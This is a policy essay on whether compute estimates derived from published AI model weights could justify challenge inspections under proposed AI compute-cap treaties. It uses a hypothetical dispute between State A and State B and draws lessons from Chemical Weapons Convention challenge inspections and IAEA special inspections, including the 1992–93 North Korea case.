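# Forensic model evidence as grounds for challenge inspections under AI agreements

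## Compute caps, challenge inspections and the evidence in a published model

A compute cap is a limit that states agree to place on how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers have drafted treaties based on such caps. These treaties need a way to handle suspected violations, so the drafters borrowed the challenge inspection from arms control. This is an on-site inspection at short notice that one state can demand when it suspects another of a breach.

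Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A rival state can then analyse a model and estimate how much computation was used to train it. Negotiators would have to decide whether such an estimate is enough to justify sending inspectors into another country's data centre and, if not, what other evidence the accusing state must provide.

### What a cap counts

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training. They start from arbitrary values, run the model on enormous amounts of text or other data, and use an automatic procedure that adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the output slightly. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish training from fine-tuning, which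 later refines the model's behaviour, and from inference, the use of the model to do work. A developer who publishes the weights releases the product of this training but keeps the training data, the logs and the electricity bills.

"Compute" refers both to calculation and to the hardware that performs it. Calculation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, a number so large that it is written as a power of ten. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, a thousand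 H100s would reach 10^24 in about twelve days.

Under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants states to halt work on AI far more capable than humans, nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A state must report any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts and accept monitoring of it. The cap is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, which took about 3 x 10^24 FLOP. The drafters count operations either as they occur or converted to a standard 16-bit format, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer gains nothing by switching to less precise arithmetic.

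Scher and colleagues would rather limit dangerous abilities than computation, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it, and computing operations are easy to define and measure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives independent scientists' views rather than the UN's, adds practical reasons to limit compute. The most capable models need a great deal of it, and the amount has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips take up space and are easier to monitor than data or code. Chips also can't be copied like software, so governments can withhold them, as export controls already show. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

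Compute is a proxy for ability, and it becomes less accurate over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve, which is why they couple their cap with restrictions on research. This change also makes violations harder to prove. The cap limits the number of operations, so a state that shows a published model to be alarmingly good has not yet shown that anybody exceeded it. The developer may have used better data or a better method.

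### What a challenge inspection is for

Routine monitoring starts from what a state declares. Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count its chips and compare its records with its reports. Undeclared sites are harder to check because, as Harack and colleagues note, a state can easily demonstrate that something exists but can hardly ever demonstrate that it does not. State B may open every data centre on its list without proving that there are no others. Counting chips helps to some extent, because the supply is finite and the more chips a state can account for, the fewer remain for a hidden project. Secret chip production would undermine this method. Satellites and spies can reveal in broad terms how another state is investing in chips and power, but they do not give reliable, detailed knowledge of the calculations it runs.

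A challenge inspection provision lets a state that suspects another of non-compliance request an inspection at a place of its choosing. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party this right for the sole purpose of "clarifying and resolving any questions concerning possible non-compliance", and Scher and colleagues modelled their own provision on it. The state that asks for the inspection is the requesting state, and the state on whose territory it takes place is the inspected state.

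An inspection can harm even an innocent state, because inspectors who come to check one thing see others. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that they would expose his security apparatus to foreign powers planning to attack him. A data centre may hold unpublished models, customers' files and military work, so its owner has good reason to refuse entry to a rival acting on a hunch. An owner hiding an illegal training run would make the same objection. A treaty therefore has to require enough evidence from the requesting state to prevent it from using inspections to spy, but not so much that no state can ever obtain one.

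The requesting state can get published weights without spies or permission. The accused state can repeat the analysis on the same file, which is rarely possible with evidence from satellite images or informants.

### No right of inspection yet

These arrangements are still only proposals. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and as of late November 2026 no state appears to have a treaty right to inspect another state's AI facilities. The accord that President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported at the time. It concerns the companies' internal controls and outside auditors and is not an agreement between states.

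Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed that month to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. It comes with a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that neither has a mechanism for verification or enforcement.

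The November news did not change this. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on plans for the two countries to exchange practices for testing models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* mentions no limit on compute and no inspections. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, even the agreement on human control appears in no written statement from the talks, and Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

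MIRI's *Summary* of the draft outlines a path in which secure channels between officials come early and verifiable limits on training follow only after further rounds of disclosure and negotiation. The two governments are near the beginning of that path. For now, anyone studying how a right of inspection would work has to reason from older treaties, drafts and hypothetical cases.

### The case of State A and State B

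Suppose that State A and State B have joined an agreement that takes two figures from MIRI's draft: a compute cap of 10^24 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^22 FLOP above which a state must declare a training run and accept monitoring of it. A developer in State B publishes the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters. The model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every piece of input. State B has declared the training run at 5 x 10^23 FLOP, half the cap. State A suspects that the real figure was higher.

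The dispute is about how long the developer trained the model. Its size is not in dispute, since anyone with the file can count the weights. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By that rule, the declared compute corresponds to about 10 trillion tokens and the cap to about 21 trillion.

State A might be alleging that the true figure was 7 x 10^23, which would make the declaration wrong but leave the run under the cap, or that it was 1.5 x 10^24, which would also make the run illegal. An innocent explanation is easier to imagine for the smaller discrepancy, because under the draft by Scher and colleagues a state reports its estimate of the compute before the run begins, and runs can overshoot.

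Declared training runs above the threshold are monitored, and under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present to approve them. So if State A is right about the compute, either the monitors missed something or part of the training took place where there were no monitors.

### What State A has to show

State A must show that training the model took more compute than the agreement allowed or than State B declared. It must also show that the training happened after the rule took effect, that this particular developer did it, and that it happened at a particular place. Good evidence for one of these claims may be useless for another.

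The weights bear most directly on compute. State A can use them to produce a forensic compute estimate, which is based on the finished model rather than the developer's records and includes an error range. The range matters as much as the central figure because State B's declaration differs from the cap by only a factor of two. An estimate of between 4 x 10^23 and 2 x 10^24 would fit an honest declaration, a careless one and a flagrant violation equally well.

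A model's publication date shows only that training had ended by then. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that developers had already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and releasing one of these would break no rule about new training. Under their draft, however, any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as "post-training", for which the limit is ten times lower, at 10^23 FLOP. State B's declared run of 5 x 10^23 FLOP would be legal if the developer had started from scratch. If the developer had started from a model that predates the agreement, the run would be five times the limit, and State B would have declared its own violation. State A therefore has to establish when the training began and whether it started from scratch or from an older model.

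The developer named on a download page may not have trained the model, since companies can copy, rename or build on one another's weights. Under MIRI's draft, each state promises not to exceed the cap and not to let anyone within its jurisdiction do so. If the developer in State B took over a model that a company in State C had trained, the excess compute may be State C's responsibility, in which case State A has accused the wrong government.

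Finally, inspectors need to know where the model was trained. The developer's office address is not enough, because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions. The training may also have been split between sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread the training of large models over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Small sites may be hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. By the arithmetic above, 1,000 H100s can reach the cap in under two weeks, so a run of the size that State A suspects could take place in a data centre that no intelligence service has noticed.

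Under MIRI's draft, the parties must assume that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. The accuser therefore doesn't have to prove intent, which would be nearly impossible, but the case depends heavily on the compute figure. An 8-billion-parameter model that went slightly over the cap would fall under the same presumption as a secret project many times its size.

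### Asking, demanding access, declaring a breach

State A does not need all of this at once, because it has different things it might do with the evidence.

State A can ask State B about the model. Arms-control lawyers call a formal exchange of this kind clarification, in which the accused state answers a concern before or instead of an inspection. Under MIRI's proposal, the accused state has five days to respond. If State A is wrong, the question will have taken some of State B's staff time and may have irritated its officials. A reasoned doubt about the compute figure and evidence linking the model to State B should therefore be enough to justify asking. State A can ask for the facts it lacks, including when the developer trained the model, from what starting point, and on which machines.

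Demanding access is more serious, since an innocent State B may lose secrets that it cannot get back. State A needs to identify a place and have reason to think that something there would settle whether a violation occurred. It should not have to prove the violation first, because with proof it would not need to inspect. MIRI's draft requires "credible information", which largely leaves open how much evidence short of proof is enough.

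Declaring a breach requires proof that the training exceeded the compute cap, that it happened after the rule took effect, and that State B is responsible for it. The location of the training also matters because it may determine which state had jurisdiction, though inspectors who have visited the site can supply much of the missing evidence. The standard of proof should be much higher than for an inspection. According to MIRI, a confirmed violation could lead to tighter monitoring, sanctions or the surrender of AI hardware, and in the extreme case to a targeted cyber or military attack.

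Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Someone who shares that fear might argue that states should act on thin evidence, because a missed violation is so much worse than a false alarm. The argument has force for questions and, to a degree, for inspections, since an unnecessary visit is a bearable mistake. It is much weaker for a finding of breach. If such a finding led a state to bomb a data centre because an error range was too narrow, that would be a catastrophe too, and few states would go on declaring their training runs after the first such mistake.

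## Requesting an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs it. A Director-General leads the OPCW's inspectors and officials, who make up its Technical Secretariat, and an Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the Secretariat. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspection right for AI on this treaty, so it is the best available guide to what State A would have to do.

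### What the request must contain

Article IX of the treaty and Part X of its Verification Annex govern the procedure. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes them as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, respectively.

Any party may request an inspection of any other, acting alone and without having to show that it has suffered harm. It may choose any place on the other state's territory or under that state's control, declared or not. In a chapter on the system in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), the international lawyer Masahiko Asada adds that a state may make or receive any number of requests, and that the inspected state has no right to refuse.

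The request must specify the state to be inspected, the inspectors' point of entry, the size and type of the site, and an observer the requesting state wants to send. It must also state which provisions the other state may have broken, describe what it may have done and in what circumstances, and include "all appropriate information on the basis of which the concern has arisen".

The treaty does not define "appropriate". *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries talked through a whole imaginary inspection. The experts observed that the treaty sets no standard of evidence and requires only a "concern". In their view, a request needs enough detail to warrant an investigation but can fall far short of conclusive proof, and the accuser need not reveal its sources.

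In their scenario, the United States suspects an invented country of making chemical weapons at a state-owned industrial complex. An American paediatrician, back from humanitarian work in the country, reports that a man from the complex, whose name she doesn't know, told her that a plant there was making "gas warfare agents". American intelligence has also intercepted a telephone call in which two plant managers argue about a shortage of ingredients for a defence ministry order, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. The inspectors' instructions list a report by a US citizen and photographs among the grounds for concern. This evidence would not be enough for a criminal conviction, but the inspection goes ahead in the scenario.

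The rules on location are much stricter. The accuser may leave the address out of its initial request, but must supply it in time for the inspected state to have it 12 hours before the inspectors land. The accuser should then give coordinates, to the nearest second (about 30 metres on the ground) if possible, and a diagram of the perimeter it wants inspected. The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building.

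If an AI agreement copied these rules, State A could complete most of the inspection request using evidence from the published model. It would cite the compute cap and the duty to declare, and attach its forensic compute estimate. But it would also have to specify a perimeter around a particular data centre, and the weights may be of little help in identifying the site.

The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks that it contains what Part X requires. If something is missing, the Director-General helps the requesting state correct the request. Article IX does not require the Director-General to judge whether the accusation is likely to be true. Preparations begin once the request is complete.

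### The stop vote

The Executive Council receives the request at the same time as the Director-General and has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) require the Council to meet within those 12 hours. They also confirm that a decision to stop the inspection needs three quarters of all members, not just of those who vote, which is 31 of the 41 members.

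A member that abstains or misses the meeting therefore helps the requesting state. Having the two states in the dispute on the Council also helps it, because neither may vote but both still count towards the 41. Only 39 members can then vote, and nine of them can save the request by not voting. The OPCW allots ten seats to its group of Western European and other states. If the requesting state held one of those seats and the accused state held a seat from another group, the other nine members of the requesting state's group could save the request by abstaining or missing the meeting.

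Tucker notes that many representatives are based in Brussels and may not reach The Hague in time to vote, or may not get instructions from their governments. The workshop considered a vote to block an inspection extremely unlikely.

An approval vote would work differently. Suppose both parties to a dispute sit on the Council and, of the other 39 members, 20 want the inspection, 10 oppose it and 9 are undecided. Under the stop vote, the inspection goes ahead because its opponents are 21 votes short of blocking it. If approval instead required two thirds of all members, the Council's ordinary majority for matters of substance, the supporters would need 28 votes and would fail.

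The stop vote also changes what the members argue about. Asada, who calls it a "red light" formula, expects them to debate mainly whether the request is frivolous or abusive, and concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically. Opponents have to persuade 31 governments within 12 hours that the complaint is not serious, so a request made in good faith should survive even if the accuser cannot show that a violation is likely.

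A request based on an estimate as wide as 4 x 10^23 to 2 x 10^24 FLOP would be hard to dismiss as frivolous, even though the estimate could not prove that State B broke the cap. The request would be easier to dismiss if State A complained only that the model was alarmingly capable, since the cap does not restrict capability.

Asada does not record why the negotiators chose a stop vote over an approval vote, but the treaty suggests a reason. Article IX gives parties the right to an inspection "anywhere without delay" and forbids the Council's deliberations from delaying one. An approval vote would have let the accused state's friends block an inspection by abstaining, and a long debate would have given a violator time to clean up. An approval vote would also have weakened deterrence, which Asada says depends on a real possibility of inspection at any time.

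The negotiators instead put the protections for an innocent state at a later stage. The host can negotiate the perimeter and use managed access to shield unrelated secrets. Asada describes the slow timetable and managed access as a compromise between conflicting interests. One clause lets the host take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches, reportedly because the United States insisted on it. A state that could not realistically stop an inspection could therefore still limit it considerably.

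### From notification to departure

Part X sets these limits for a site that the inspected state has not declared:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The inspected state receives the request and the location |
| Up to 12 hours after landing | The inspected state starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Up to 24 hours after landing | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
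| Up to 36 hours after landing | It brings the team to the perimeter |
| Up to 108 hours after landing | It gives the team access within the requested perimeter |
| For up to 84 hours | The team inspects, with more time only if the inspected state agrees |

Most of the delay comes from the argument about the perimeter. The host may propose a different line if it encloses the whole requested area. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's line becomes final. A host that uses all its time can keep the inspectors outside for four and a half days after they land. If they then use their full 84 hours, they finish eight days after landing. The delay is much shorter at a declared chemical plant, which the team must reach within 24 hours and enter after no more than three hours of briefing and planning.

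The operators of a secret site have about five days to prepare, including the 12 hours' notice. Asada cites arms control experts who considered this acceptable because traces of chemical production remain in the reaction vessels even after thorough washing. The inspectors can also watch the exits and take air and soil samples as soon as they arrive at the perimeter.

An AI agreement could not safely use that timetable, since deleting a training log takes seconds. Monitoring the exits would not help much either, because Part X exempts people and private cars leaving the site from inspection, and someone could carry out a hard drive in a coat pocket.

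### The penalty for abuse

The inspectors send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. The inspected state sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and can ask the Secretariat to withhold confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The Council then reviews the final report and considers whether there was a violation, whether the request was within the scope of the Convention, and whether the requesting state abused its right.

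The Council considers abuse separately from non-compliance, so a request is not abusive merely because the inspectors found nothing. If the Council finds abuse, Article IX directs it to examine whether the requesting state should bear some of the cost. The Council may also take "appropriate measures to redress the situation", but payment is the only penalty the article names. Under its ordinary rule, the Council would need 28 votes even to require payment.

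A state that wanted to look inside a rival's facility might be willing to pay for flights and inspectors' time. The host's protection comes mostly from the inspection rules. Nobody from the requesting state may join the inspection team, the requesting state's observer needs the host's agreement, and the team may not record information that is clearly unrelated to the concern. The embarrassment of being found to have raised a false alarm may also discourage abuse, though this has never been tested.

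### No request on record

As of late November 2026, no state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection.

The evidence for the early years is firm. Tucker reported no requests in the first five years, and Asada found none in the first eight. Some people in 1992 had predicted at least three or four a year, as Robert Mathews, an Australian chemical weapons specialist, recalls in another chapter of Thakur and Haru.

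For later years, the evidence is that no request appears in the following records. OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) notes a paper on the Secretariat's readiness to conduct a challenge inspection, but the only Article IX action it records is a request by Mauritania, Chad and Benin for clarification from Sudan. In November 2026 the British government was still urging Sudan to conduct its own investigation into allegations of chemical weapons use, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. A first challenge inspection would have been a major event at the OPCW, so these documents would probably have mentioned it.

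The OPCW's budget crisis makes this a bad time for a state to request the first challenge inspection. According to the Reuters report *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Straits Times, 2026), the OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its full dues. The new Director-General told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

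### Why states have held back

States have suspected others of violating the convention. At a review conference in 2003, the United States accused Iran of stockpiling blister, blood and choking agents and of having made some nerve agents, but it did not ask for an inspection. Asada offers several explanations, mostly with the United States in mind.

One explanation is fear of retaliation. Iran answered the 2003 accusation by accusing the United States of violations, and it could have answered an inspection request in the same way. The American law that implements the Convention lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, but the Convention has no such exception, so a refusal would have put the United States in breach. This is a good explanation of American caution, but 167 states had joined by June 2005, and many of them must have had much less to fear from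 an inspection in return. Fear of retaliation would matter more under an AI agreement between two states with large AI industries. If companies in State A also publish their models' weights, State B can use them to estimate compute and quickly answer State A's request with its own.

Another is the risk to intelligence sources. Tucker's experts assumed that whatever an accuser tells the Council will probably leak, and they advised using press reports and other public material as far as possible. This risk can't be the only reason, since the United States was willing to accuse Iran in public and the treaty does not require an accuser to name its sources. But Iran would learn much more about what the United States can see, and whom it may have been talking to, from a perimeter drawn around a particular building than from a statement that Iran has nerve agents. If the weights were published,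 State A would avoid this problem when arguing about compute, but would face it as soon as it had to name the data centre.

The strongest explanation seems to be fear that the inspectors would find nothing. Asada points out that the public may take an inspection without findings as proof of innocence, even if the inspectors looked in the wrong place. The accuser would then be in a worse position than before. In his view, Washington would find it harder to justify acting alone against a state that had just passed an inspection, and might prefer to leave the state under suspicion.

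The practical limits Tucker describes make this fear reasonable. The Secretariat estimated that a team could collect and analyse only about five to seven samples on site in the time available. In his introduction, Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions, but might find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggested a violation. Unlike the worry about retaliation, this fear applies to every accuser, and it grows as the accuser becomes less certain about the site.

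States can also turn to the gentler clarification procedure, which Mathews says several have used to resolve their concerns. Developing countries regard a challenge inspection as a last resort after such exchanges, while developed countries deny that anyone has to seek clarification first. Asada thinks the developed countries have the better reading of the treaty, under which parties "should" try to resolve doubts among themselves but keep the right to request an inspection regardless. As a matter of diplomacy, workshop participants thought that many governments would take an unannounced request as a "slap in the face".

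The OPCW has also gained access to suspected sites in other ways. Its Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission that investigated alleged chemical attacks in Syria (International Peace Institute, 2017). More recently, Syria's new government has let the organisation in voluntarily. In the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, Syria's delegate describes eight deployments to 23 sites with unrestricted access.

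These alternatives account for many of the requests that states never made, but not for the lack of requests in disputes that stayed open. The OPCW Council received Sudan's answers in June 2025 and decided to keep the matter under consideration. Britain was still pressing Sudan 17 months later. Voluntary access depends on a government that wants to cooperate, and Syria's did only after a change of regime.

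Disuse also discourages later requests, because the longer states wait, the more hostile the first request will look. By 2002 the OPCW had carried out hundreds of routine inspections but no challenge inspections, and Tucker's experts thought it was no longer possible to present challenge inspections as a normal part of the system.

### Whether an unused right deters

Defenders of the system can reply that the right to request an inspection deters violations even if no government uses it. A government considering a secret weapons plant knows that inspectors might arrive at any address with little notice and that exposure could bring sanctions, so it may decide not to build the plant. If deterrence worked perfectly, there would be no secret plants to inspect. Asada regards deterrence as the main purpose of challenge inspections.

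The argument is hard to test, because a government that gave up a secret programme for this reason would be unlikely to announce it. But the possibility of an inspection clearly failed to persuade at least one government, Syria's, to give up all its chemical weapons. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which the OPCW later confirmed had been destroyed. After Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, inspectors and the new authorities discovered large quantities of lethal chemical weapons that his government had never declared, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. For more than a decade, any party to the Convention could have demanded an inspection of the places where he kept them, but none appears to have done so.

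Some of the strongest supporters of challenge inspections doubted that the threat of one would remain credible if states never used it. Britain argued that their deterrent power came from the prospect of reasonably frequent inspections, and it wanted to make them more routine. India objected that entering another's house should not be "a casual, routine, repetitive activity". Britain's argument is stronger on deterrence, because a potential violator who has watched other states decline to use the right for almost thirty years has good reason to discount it. India's objection is about abuse, and the Convention's mild penalty for abusive requests does little to address it.

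Britain had foreseen the problem. In 1989 it proposed an additional "ad hoc inspection", which a state could request without alleging a breach, to check whether a facility was doing something that the treaty prohibited or required it to declare. Developing countries thought this too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more inspectors in their factories. South Africa suggested something similar in 2000, a technical visit that would not be politically charged.

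Asada saw little chance of adding an inspection that requires no accusation to the convention afterwards, because states that already receive industry inspections every year would not accept another burden without getting something in return. He suggested that a state start the practice of challenge inspections by requesting one of a friendly country over a technical question. Negotiators of an AI agreement could more easily include an inspection without an accusation, since they can write it in from the start. State A could then ask to check the records of State B's declared training run before accusing anyone of lying about it.

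## Requesting an inspection under IAEA safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not using nuclear material to make them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges these states to declare their nuclear material and let the Agency's inspectors verify the declaration, under arrangements called safeguards. The inspectors work for the Agency's Secretariat, led by a Director General who answers to a Board of Governors from 35 member states.

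The IAEA can request a special inspection when it wants to look somewhere outside its routine programme, and no other state has to make an accusation first. An AI agreement could adopt the same arrangement. State A would give its compute estimate to an international agency, whose staff would decide whether State B needed to provide an explanation.

### The adequacy test

The IAEA bases its agreements with these states on a model text, INFCIRC/153. In a routine inspection, inspectors may visit only agreed "strategic points" and examine the records the state must keep. An inspection is special if it goes beyond the routine number of visits or involves places or information that inspectors could not otherwise see.

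Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection in two situations. The first is when the Agency wants to verify a state's report of an unusual incident, such as a possible loss of material. The second is when the Agency considers that the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities".

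Under the second test, the Secretariat has to identify a question that it is responsible for answering and cannot answer with the information it has. It does not have to allege a violation or say how likely one is. Because the test concerns what the Agency knows rather than what the state has done, a state that had lost its records could fail it even if it were honest, and good forgeries could let a dishonest state pass.

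The Agency's grounds for requesting an inspection therefore depend on how far those responsibilities extend. For its first two decades under these agreements, the Agency in practice concentrated on material and facilities that states had declared. In 1991 it discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere. The Board then confirmed that the Agency must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct, and so must look for material that a state has left out. If an AI agreement made its agency responsible only for checking declared training runs, the agency could have all the information it needed about those runs and so have no grounds to ask about an undeclared data centre.

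Paragraph 77 requires the state and the Agency to consult at once when a special inspection may be needed, and the Agency obtains the extra access "in agreement with the State". Those consultations normally include advance notice of the inspectors' arrival, so a special inspection can hardly be a surprise.

If the state does not agree, the dispute can go to the Board or to three arbitrators. INFCIRC/153, an IAEA text hosted on the Federation of American Scientists' site, sets out two faster routes. Under paragraph 18, the Board can decide that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" and call on it to act without delay, even while a dispute is pending. Under paragraph 19, the Board can find that the Agency is unable to verify that no material has been diverted, and report this to the UN Security Council. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure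 it, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration.

If a state refuses a special inspection, access requires a vote by the IAEA Board of Governors, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it.

### Why the Agency was reluctant

Leaving the decision to a secretariat removes some of the risks that have discouraged states from requesting challenge inspections. The inspected state could not retaliate by demanding to inspect the agency. If a visit found nothing, an agency that had only said its information was incomplete would be less embarrassed than a government that had accused a rival of cheating.

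But the state under inspection may not notice the difference. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former Agency official recalls that nobody was using special inspections in the early 1990s. People felt that a state facing one was under suspicion, whatever the text said. The Agency turned to the procedure in North Korea only after its other political options had run out.

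### The plutonium and the waste

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it submitted its initial report, a list of its nuclear material and installations. The list included a large, nearly finished plant that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The plant was for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium can be used in bombs, and the process leaves radioactive waste. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, and had obtained a small amount of plutonium from damaged fuel rods.

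Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and waste. Work in Iraq had greatly improved their methods, and a participant in the PNNL discussion says the North Koreans did not know how powerful the analysis had become. The North Koreans readily let the inspectors take the samples they wanted.

By July 1992, the results no longer fitted North Korea's declaration. The isotopes in a sample (variants of an element with different masses) help analysts estimate how long the fuel was in a reactor and when it was processed. Director General Hans Blix listed the main discrepancies in a briefing to the Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993). The composition of the waste indicated that there should be more plutonium than North Korea had declared, and the composition of the declared plutonium indicated that there should be more waste. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves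 that did not match, and said there should be two more gloves somewhere. The analyses also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, not one.

The samples therefore showed that undeclared plutonium existed, but not how much. Blix told the Council that the analysis could not establish whether there were "grams or kilograms". Grams might have come from a laboratory experiment that North Korea had failed to report, while several kilograms might have been enough for a bomb.

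The Agency could act without knowing the quantity because North Korea had to declare all its plutonium. An AI agency would sometimes be in the same position. Suppose its analysts estimate that State B's model took between 7 x 10^23 and 2 x 10^24 FLOP to train. Even the lowest figure is above the 5 x 10^23 that State B declared, so the agency would have good reason to ask for the training records. It would have no basis for declaring that State B had broken the cap of 10^24, because the cap falls within the estimated range and State B may only have under-reported the training.

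An estimate whose range excludes the declared figure contradicts the declaration, as the North Korean samples did, while one whose range includes it only fails to confirm the declaration. The adequacy test does not clearly separate these two situations and, read literally, might let an agency demand access whenever its own measurements were imprecise. Negotiators could prevent this by requiring the agency to identify a specific inconsistency and give the state a chance to explain it first.

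### The two sites

The samples indicated that there should be more waste but did not show where it was. To locate it, the Agency relied on satellite pictures from another state.

In September 1992, North Korea let Agency officials briefly visit two places at its Nyongbyon nuclear centre that the Agency believed were connected with waste. The officials concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other was a building under military control, where they saw some military equipment but nothing nuclear. Their hosts told them that it had one storey, but satellite pictures from different stages of its construction later showed a lower storey, which landscaping had hidden, with a layout that strongly suggested waste disposal.

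Other pictures showed workers covering a different location at Nyongbyon with earth that autumn. Trees and shrubs replaced the road to it. The location's layout closely resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the Agency already knew about.

Blix told the Council that the search concentrated on waste because it is harder to hide than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste that has to be stored. Samples from the two sites might have settled whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium.

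The Agency knew from the samples that waste was missing, and the satellite pictures gave it a place to look. Without the samples, the pictures would have shown only some odd landscaping at the second site. In the case of State A and State B, the published weights correspond to the samples, so State A would still need something like the pictures to know where to look.

### From questions to a formal request

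Before it demanded anything, the Agency took more samples, requested operating records and sought explanations from the North Korean authorities, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). At a meeting in Vienna that began on 30 November 1992, Blix told North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, that the Agency needed to return to the building and take samples from its lower level. He relied on an earlier North Korean invitation to visit any site because he thought an informal visit would be less dramatic than a special inspection. The minister's delegation replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be normal, but did not refuse outright.

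A senior mission to Pyongyang in January 1993 explained that the Agency could not confirm North Korea's report while the inconsistencies remained. An inspection team then spent nearly two weeks in discussions there without obtaining satisfactory explanations or access to the sites.

On 9 February, Blix formally requested a special inspection, the first such request for an undeclared site. He attached a list of the main inconsistencies, asked for historical and waste records, and specified the two locations where the Agency wanted to take samples. The request came about seven months after the first inconsistencies emerged.

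This process was much more demanding than the one a requesting state must follow under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It gave North Korea repeated chances to clear itself and gave the Board a detailed account of the Agency's requests and North Korea's responses, but it also gave North Korea months to prepare. The Agency could tolerate some delay because waste, unlike a training log, is bulky and remains radioactive.

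### North Korea's objections

North Korea said that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear activities. The IAEA answered that being military could not exempt a site from inspection if there was reason to think it relevant to safeguards. Otherwise, any state could keep inspectors out of a nuclear store by putting a few soldiers in it. Blix offered arrangements to protect North Korea's legitimate secrets, and stressed that all he wanted to know about the building was what the rooms under its floor were for.

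North Korea also objected that the Agency had used information from a third party. In its statement of 12 March, it accused the United States of fabricating the intelligence and argued that submitting to the inspection would legitimise American espionage and lead to demands to inspect one military site after another. The two countries were still formally at war, so North Korea had some reason to fear exposing military sites, even if it had something to hide.

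The Agency replied that its doubts came from its own samples and from information that North Korea had provided. Given those doubts, it could not ignore what it had learned about the two sites. This is a convincing answer to the claim that American intelligence had created the suspicion, but it is less convincing on the choice of sites, because the Agency's case for going to those two places rested largely on satellite images. According to the PNNL discussion, such images were not yet available commercially and remained under the control of intelligence agencies, so other governments could not buy their own to check them.

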